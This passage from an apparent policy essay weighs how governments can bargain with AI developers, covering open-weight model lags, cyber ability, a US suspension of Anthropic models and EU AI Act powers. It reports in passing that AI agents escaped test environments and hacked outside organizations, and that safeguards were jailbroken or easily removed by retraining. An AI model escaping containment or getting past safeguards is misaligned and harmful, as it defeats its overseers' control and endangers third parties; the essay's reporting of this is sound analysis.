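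The lag is longer for hacking and defense against it. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, had found two earlier open models to be four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The two estimates come from different tests, so they don't show that the gap has started to widen again.

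| What the test measured | Open-weight model | Date of estimate | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall ability (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | 93 days |
| Overall ability (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 177 days |
| Overall ability (Epoch AI) | The best at each date | May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Cyber ability (AISI) | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
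| Cyber ability (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Open-weight models are usually cheaper as well. AISI compared the costs of pairs of models on tasks that both solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. The difference was much larger between Claude Opus 4.5, at $12.50, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, at $0.28.

Comparing costs is harder when the cheaper model fails more often. Suppose an open model costs a tenth as much per task as a closed one but solves 40% of tasks, while the closed one solves 80%. If an agency can spot failures automatically, the open model costs it a fifth as much per solved task. If a programmer has to find and repair the failures, the programmer's wages could easily exceed the savings.

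### What a lag in months hides

For repetitive work such as sorting an agency's incoming letters, a model that is good enough remains so after better ones are released. A government therefore loses little by using a model that is three months, or even a year, behind the leading ones. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will take a growing share of this work.

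Open-weight models trail in other office work. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared Fable 5 with Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, and found one of the clearest gaps in professional knowledge work. Fable 5 led by 92 Elo points, which means that graders would prefer its work in about 63% of comparisons. DeepSeek V4-Pro also scored 41% at finding several facts in a very long text, against 89% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a difference that would matter to a ministry with long case files.

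Kimi K3 did better at programming, ranking first at building websites when it came out and nearly tying with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of command-line work. Most of these results come from the developers themselves. Mozilla campaigns for open-source software, so its findings against open models are more believable than those in their favor.

Open models have caught up in only some cyber skills. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding software flaws, slightly above Mythos 5's 83.8%. On a test of turning flaws into working attacks, it scored 54.4%, while Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage simulated attacks at least once in tests by the security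 firm Irregular, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model.

These scores make GLM-5.3 look like a good substitute for Mythos 5 for defenders, who mostly need to find and fix flaws, but they don't measure how early defenders get access. When a developer publishes weights, attackers and defenders get the model on the same day, so a state that relies on open models gets no head start. Anthropic instead gave selected defenders its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, almost five months before GLM-5.3's weights became public. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software during that time.

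Even a few days' delay can matter in network defense. Firefox's programmers publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update, and Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. A six-month lag may therefore remove most of what a government would be paying for in network defense.

### Did substitutes end the June suspension?

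Michael Aaron Cody's *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Foreign Policy In Focus, 2026) argues that the government could not keep Anthropic's models off the market because others offered much the same thing. Its main example is GPT-5.5, which OpenAI could keep selling. In a British test, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview had completed it more often.

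Cody makes a good case that the order did little for security, but a weaker case that substitutes such as GPT-5.5 led to its withdrawal. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 in April, and Lutnick still issued the order in June, so something else must explain why he withdrew it 18 days later. Even if Cody is right, GPT-5.5 is a closed model, so the episode is not evidence that open-weight models weaken a developer's bargaining position.

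Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on June 16, during the suspension. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described it as a rival to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at about half the running cost. The US government's testers at CAISI rated it lower in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. CAISI published the assessment a week after the controls ended, but officials may have seen early results. On those results, no open-weight model could replace Fable 5 or Mythos 5 in June.

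If substitutes had forced Lutnick to act, customers should have been leaving Anthropic during the suspension. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) reports that by then the start-up Lindy had moved all its traffic to DeepSeek, and Coinbase and Shopify had deployed several Chinese open models. But they did so to cut costs, and nothing suggests that the order influenced them.

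Traffic figures don't show customers leaving Anthropic either. Mozilla reports that DeepSeek overtook Google on August 3 to become the developer with the most requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models. That was a month after Fable 5 returned. These figures leave out customers who buy directly from a developer, so they could miss some switching. But most of Fable 5's users had little reason to leave, since they had used the model for only three days before losing it.

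Anthropic's concessions better fit the timing of the government's decision to drop the order. Fortune (2026) reports that the order set off "intensive talks" and that Lutnick said the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic on Fable's "alignment" with US interests. The company trained a stricter classifier and made commitments about future models. Even Cody writes that the government dropped the order once Anthropic had negotiated additional safeguards.

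The government's treatment of OpenAI also counts against the claim that substitutes had made restrictions pointless. That same month, it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, the closest substitute for Anthropic's models.

Substitutes may still have made both sides more willing to settle. A government gains less from keeping a model off the market if attackers can use another one, and critics were complaining that the restrictions helped China. Anthropic also had more to lose from a long suspension, because its customers could have switched to other models. So even if substitutes sped up the agreement, they did not necessarily improve Anthropic's terms.

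### Running a model without its developer

A government needs hardware to use an open model independently. According to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the model needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, so it would fit on two Nvidia H200 chips. Since the model has 320 billion parameters, that figure must refer to a compressed version, and compression can make a model's answers worse.

Running an open-weight model also requires staff to do what a closed model's developer would otherwise do. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* lists access controls, logging, monitoring and security testing. In a survey of software developers, Mozilla found that open models reached everyday use 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Asked about challenges, 27% named the cost of computing, 24% maintenance and 23% difficult deployment, while only 17% said the models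 were not good enough.

A government can avoid much of this work by paying a cloud provider to run the model. It then depends on the provider, which another state may be able to pressure. But any provider can run the same files, so the government can switch if its provider gives in to that pressure, as long as another has spare chips.

Many governments would hesitate to use a Chinese model for sensitive work. If they run it on their own machines, no data has to go to China, which solves the problem that worried regulators in Italy and South Korea. But any flaws or biases in the weights would remain, and testing may miss them. CAISI called GLM-5.2's results on safeguards and security "mixed".

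Governments that want to avoid Chinese models have other choices, but on Raschka's index Ergo is 84 days further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro. The French company Mistral also published the weights of a trillion-parameter model, Large 4, in October 2026, as The Next Web reported. Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models in December, so Large 4 is presumably more than 93 days behind too. A European ministry that distrusts both Washington and Beijing might still prefer Large 4. The ministry could also use Ergo, since the United States can't recall a copy that has already been downloaded.

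### Will developers keep publishing?

An open-weight model gives a government a lasting alternative only if developers keep releasing better ones. If the releases stop, the government keeps its copy, but the copy becomes outdated, just as a model that a developer delivered before a dispute would.

Developers may stop releasing model weights for commercial reasons, since a developer that leads its competitors has less reason to give its best work away. Alibaba publishes the weights of many Qwen models, but Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max, the company's September 2025 flagship, as available only through an API. According to Bloomberg, Alibaba also did not release the weights of its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, in November 2026.

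Developers can also hold back the abilities that governments most want. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. A developer could also leave material about cyberattacks out of an open-weight model's training data, which would make the model a worse substitute for network defense than its overall score suggested.

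There is little evidence so far that Beijing is restricting open-weight releases. *AI's new gatekeepers* (Li, 2026) said in July that both the United States and China were tightening their grip on leading models. But Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in August and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's in November, and each was the strongest Chinese open model of its kind when it came out. Z.ai had delayed its release, citing safety, and there is no public sign that the government ordered the delay. Beijing could still stop releases if it decided they helped its rivals more than they helped Chinese companies. Mozilla says Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

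Open developers may also depend on closed ones. According to Axios, researchers at the firm Graphistry suspect that Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 partly on answers from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and nobody has proved the accusation. If it is true, closed developers that got better at blocking such copying would slow the development of open models that compete with their own.

### Weights that no state can recall

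Open weights also weaken a government's bargaining position, because nobody can recall weights once they are published. An order like Lutnick's could have kept Ergo from the public only if it had reached Amazon before December 1, when Amazon published the weights.

Open-weight models can also have weak safeguards from the start. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques that got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude. Claude's developer, Anthropic, competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but AISI also found that the safeguards on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro barely interfered with its tests. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai defends open access by arguing that small security teams and open-source programmers also need strong tools.

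This shortens the useful life of an order like the one in June. If open models reach the same ability within five or six months, a government that keeps a closed model off the market gains only that much time. It can use that time to do useful work, such as repairing important software. But the threat to keep the model offline weakens as more of its users can download an equivalent.

### The nearer substitute

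In most disputes, a rival's closed model is a better substitute than an open-weight model. On September 1, 2026, the four highest-scoring models on the index Mozilla used were closed and the next four were open. During the June suspension, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber outperformed Mythos 5 on key tests, while the best open model was months behind. The Pentagon also turned to OpenAI, a closed developer, when it broke with Anthropic.

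But a closed rival can also refuse a request, while the developer of an open-weight model can't take back a copy the government already has. In the earlier invented example, switching suppliers cost 30, and the government expected to lose 50 over five years because its supplier might withhold the model. Moving to a rival that was almost as likely to refuse saved only 10, less than the cost of switching. Moving to an older open-weight model would save the full 50, so the government should switch if it would lose less than 20 from that model's weaker performance.

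A government that has the weights can also retrain the model to refuse fewer requests. AISI says this is often easy. A military that mainly fears a supplier's objections might therefore choose an open-weight model that is several months out of date. If every closed developer had refused the same two uses that Anthropic refused, such a model could have been the Pentagon's best alternative.

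## What can states without chips or leading developers do?

Brazil and Australia could resist a platform because they controlled access to their markets. Most countries have little else to use against an AI developer, since they design no AI chips and have no leading developer of their own. Open-weight models reduce what these countries would lose in a dispute, but the best closed models are months ahead of them. In June 2026, many countries lost access to two of those closed models even though they weren't in a dispute with anyone.

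### An order addressed to someone else

The Commerce Department sent its order to Anthropic, and foreign users had no warning. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, among the organizations that lost access. ENISA may have lost only promised access, because the same article describes Anthropic as still negotiating with the agency days earlier.

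Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, complained that dozens of hospitals and companies had lost access in the middle of vital research, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few hospitals had probably come to depend on it. European politicians were more worried about what Washington might switch off next. Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). The European Commission, the EU's executive, said only that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners".

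Allies asked for exceptions and apparently got none. The Next Web reports that the British government sought one and was told there was "zero chance". Britain had more to offer than most countries, since its AI Security Institute had tested Fable 5 and found a jailbreak within hours. EU officials also held talks with the White House. But Lutnick's first exemptions helped only organizations in the United States, and foreign users had to wait until he withdrew the controls for everyone.

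The order changed what European politicians said more than what their governments did. The EU's main plan for reducing its dependence, the European Technological Sovereignty Package, came out on June 3, nine days before the order. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reports that the package aims to triple the EU's data center capacity in five to seven years and attract €422 billion of investment over a decade, although the Commission has not settled who will pay. Only about 10% of public cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European control.

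Businesses had few alternatives. *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’* (Birchall, 2026) cites a survey by CUDO Compute, a cloud company, in which 46% of British organizations said geopolitical instability was pushing them to keep AI work in their home market, but 43% said cost and performance mattered more than sovereignty. Anthropic said its revenue from Europe, the Middle East and Africa had grown more than ninefold in a year, so European firms were becoming more exposed even as their politicians worried.

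### The EU's powers over models

The EU has more market leverage than any other government without a leading developer, because its rules cover about 450 million people. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, to document the models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, for example from cyberattacks or a loss of human control.

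These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, though CADE's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models now in effect* notes that products already on the market have until 2027 to comply fully. The Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the separate rules on high-risk uses of AI until December 2, 2027, or until August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products. It did not postpone the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, which apply wherever the developer is based.

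The European Commission's *Article 93* and *Article 101* pages give the law's text on measures and fines, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations* covers testing.

| Power | What the Commission can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Information (Article 91) | Request documents and answers | They must be needed to assess compliance |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test a model, if necessary through independent experts | Only if the information is insufficient or the model may pose a systemic risk |
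| Measures (Article 93) | Request that a developer comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Must be "necessary and appropriate" |
| Fines (Article 101) | Up to 3% of yearly worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer gets a hearing first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine |

Article 93 lets the Commission "request" a withdrawal, and the penalty for refusing is a fine. A hypothetical developer that earns $50 billion a year worldwide, $10 billion of it in the EU, would face a maximum fine of $1.5 billion. If it left the EU to avoid the fine, it would lose that much revenue in about 55 days. But if obeying the request would cost it $3 billion, it might prefer to pay the fine. The Commission could presumably fine it again if it kept refusing, though each fine would need another hearing.

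The Commission has used these powers cautiously. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv that some makers of the most advanced models had to explain how they stop people or AI from stealing the weights and how much access they give outside evaluators (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that ignores a first request gets a second and then risks a fine.

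In October the Commission sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had escaped from test environments that summer and hacked outside organizations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. As of December 6 the Commission said it was still assessing the replies. It may not have a strong case, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. The Commission would probably have to argue that the companies had failed to assess the risks properly.

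The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, is also small. Agence Europe reports that 40 of its 140 staff work on safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Its reach may still grow. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reports that draft procedural rules would let the Commission inspect source code, model weights and the computers that host them.

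The Commission also has to consider how Washington would react. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. Less than three weeks later the US government barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law, from entering the country. An order to withdraw an American model would probably provoke a stronger response.

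### Machines, factories and memory

The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea are home to companies that AI developers need more than any one national market. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC uses these machines to manufacture nearly all leading AI chips. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies data fast enough to keep it from idling.

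| State | What it could withhold | How fast developers would feel it | What it would risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | New machines, spare parts and maintenance | Years for machines, perhaps months for maintenance | ASML's sales and its American parts |
| Taiwan | Finished AI chips | Weeks to months | TSMC's American customers and US military support |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Weeks to months | A large share of its exports, and customers lost to the American firm Micron |

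The Dutch government controls where ASML's best machines go and, under American pressure, has kept them out of China since 2019. Using the same power against the United States would be much harder, because the machines' light source comes from an ASML subsidiary in San Diego. Washington could block exports of the light source, and ASML could then not build the machines for anyone. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML could remotely disable the machines in Taiwan if China invaded. If the Dutch government used such a switch in a dispute over a chatbot, it would also cut off the supply of chips to phone makers and carmakers, including European ones.

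Taiwan could target its restrictions more precisely, since TSMC knows which chips it makes for Nvidia and which for Apple. But it cannot easily deny chips to Anthropic alone, because Anthropic rents its computers from companies that buy the chips for many customers. The United States could also do a great deal to hurt Taiwan in return, since North American customers provided about 70% of TSMC's revenue in 2024 and Taiwan relies on American weapons to deter China. Taiwan did threaten in September 2025 to restrict chip exports to South Africa, which had told it to move its representative office out of the capital and could do little to retaliate. Taiwan suspended the plan within days, after South Africa offered talks.

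Chips made up about a quarter of South Korea's exports in 2025, so refusing to sell memory chips would damage its whole economy. South Korea also belongs to Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply chains, which Nolan describes as an attempt to tie allies to American AI infrastructure.

An export restriction can hurt the country that imposes it. In 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labor, Japan tightened controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. Korean firms found other sources and developed their own, and Japanese makers of hydrogen fluoride lost much of their Korean business. Replacing ASML or TSMC would take far longer, but a threat from the Dutch or Taiwanese government would give the United States a reason to spend more on substitutes.

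These levers are therefore most useful for deterrence. If Washington tried to cut Europe off from AI permanently, the Netherlands could respond seriously by halting ASML's deliveries, but it could hardly use that lever to stop a single objectionable product. The Dutch would need their neighbors' support to threaten a halt, because the Netherlands would suffer most of the retaliation.

### Pooling markets and computers

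Countries can gain leverage by making the same demand together. Suppose a developer makes a profit of 2 a year in each of ten countries, and all ten want a safeguard that would cost it 5 a year however many countries it served. If one country demands the safeguard alone, the developer would rather leave than pay 5 to keep 2. If all ten demand it together, the developer stands to lose 20 and should comply. The EU makes a joint demand of this kind when it writes one law for 27 countries.

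Joint purchasing works less well when supplies are short. In 2020 the Commission negotiated Covid-19 vaccine contracts for all EU members, but in early 2021 AstraZeneca delivered far fewer doses than it had promised. A shared contract with an AI developer might get members better prices and stronger promises of continued service. But those promises would not bind the US government, so Anthropic would still have had to obey Lutnick even if it had signed such a contract with every country in Europe.

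Sharing computing capacity would address that weakness, but slowly. After the June order, Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed that the EU pool capacity with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom. The EU had already announced plans for "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each, probably making each much less powerful than Anthropic's site in Indiana. A consortium could run open-weight models for its members and perhaps train its own, but it would still have to buy most of its chips from American designers. It would therefore reduce its members' dependence on Anthropic more than their dependence on the US government.

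Governments have found it easier to agree on principles. On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that they promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Because the leading developers are based in the United States and China, the signatories cannot promise one another continued access to a model. The alerts could still help a country such as Canada, which might otherwise learn of a dangerous flaw from the news.

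### Products that arrive late

Developers can answer a demand by withholding their products. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would try to comply with the AI Act, still a draft, but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. Breton, then a commissioner, dismissed this as attempted blackmail. Two days after his remark, Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave.

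The retraction suggests that a threat to leave the whole European market was hard to believe, but OpenAI may still have influenced the law. In June of that year, Time reported that the company had privately lobbied EU officials not to treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default, and the Parliament's draft did not treat them that way.

Companies have since delayed particular products instead of leaving.

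| Product | Released elsewhere | Released in the EU | Reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | From March 2023 | July 2023 | Ireland's privacy regulator wanted more information |
| Meta's AI assistant | From September 2023 | March 2025 | Privacy regulators objected to training on Europeans' posts |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law |
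| Meta's Llama 3.2 vision models | September 2024 | Licence excluded people and companies based in the EU | Meta had called EU rules unpredictable |

A company loses much less by delaying a product than by leaving a market, and it can always say that it needs time to comply. This is sometimes true, so it is hard to tell caution from pressure. The three products that reached the EU did so even though the EU had not repealed the laws in question, so the delays worked poorly as threats against regulators. They may have worked better on legislators. Companies and several governments complained that strict rules were making Europe fall behind, and the AI Omnibus then postponed the high-risk rules. Developers can also withhold investment. Birchall reports that OpenAI paused plans for a British data center, citing uncertain regulation and high energy costs.

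Brazil has faced this tactic alone. In July 2024 its data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts, with a fine of 50,000 reais a day if it did not comply. About two weeks later, Meta switched off its generative AI features in Brazil. The authority lifted the ban at the end of August, after Meta agreed to notify users and give them an easier way to object. This was a real concession to users, though it left Meta free to train on the posts of those who did not object.

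### Who needs the other more?

People who think market access still gives states enough leverage can point to Brazil's dispute with Meta and to the quick concessions that followed the blocks of ChatGPT and Grok. Consumer rules usually require notices, age checks or filters, which a developer can often build once and use in many countries. Complying costs little compared with losing a market, and users can try another chatbot during a block. Even a middle-sized country can therefore enforce such rules, especially if it copies a demand the EU has already made.

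The opposing view is that this leverage disappears when the government needs the model. In an invented case, a developer earns 10 a year from a country whose banks and power companies use its newest model against hackers. The model is worth 100 a year to them, net of its price, and the best substitute is worth 60. If the government demands a change that would cost the developer 12 a year, the developer would rather leave and lose 10. The country would then lose 40 a year, so its government should drop the demand. If the substitute were worth 95, the government could hold out at a cost of only 5 a year, though the developer would still leave.

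Both views can be right about the same government. In 2026 the Commission was questioning Anthropic about agents that had broken into other organizations' systems, while ENISA hoped to use Mythos to defend European ones. The Commission could fine Anthropic over its paperwork without losing anything ENISA needed. But if it asked Anthropic to withdraw its strongest model from Europe, European defenders would lose the same tool they had lost under Lutnick's order in June.
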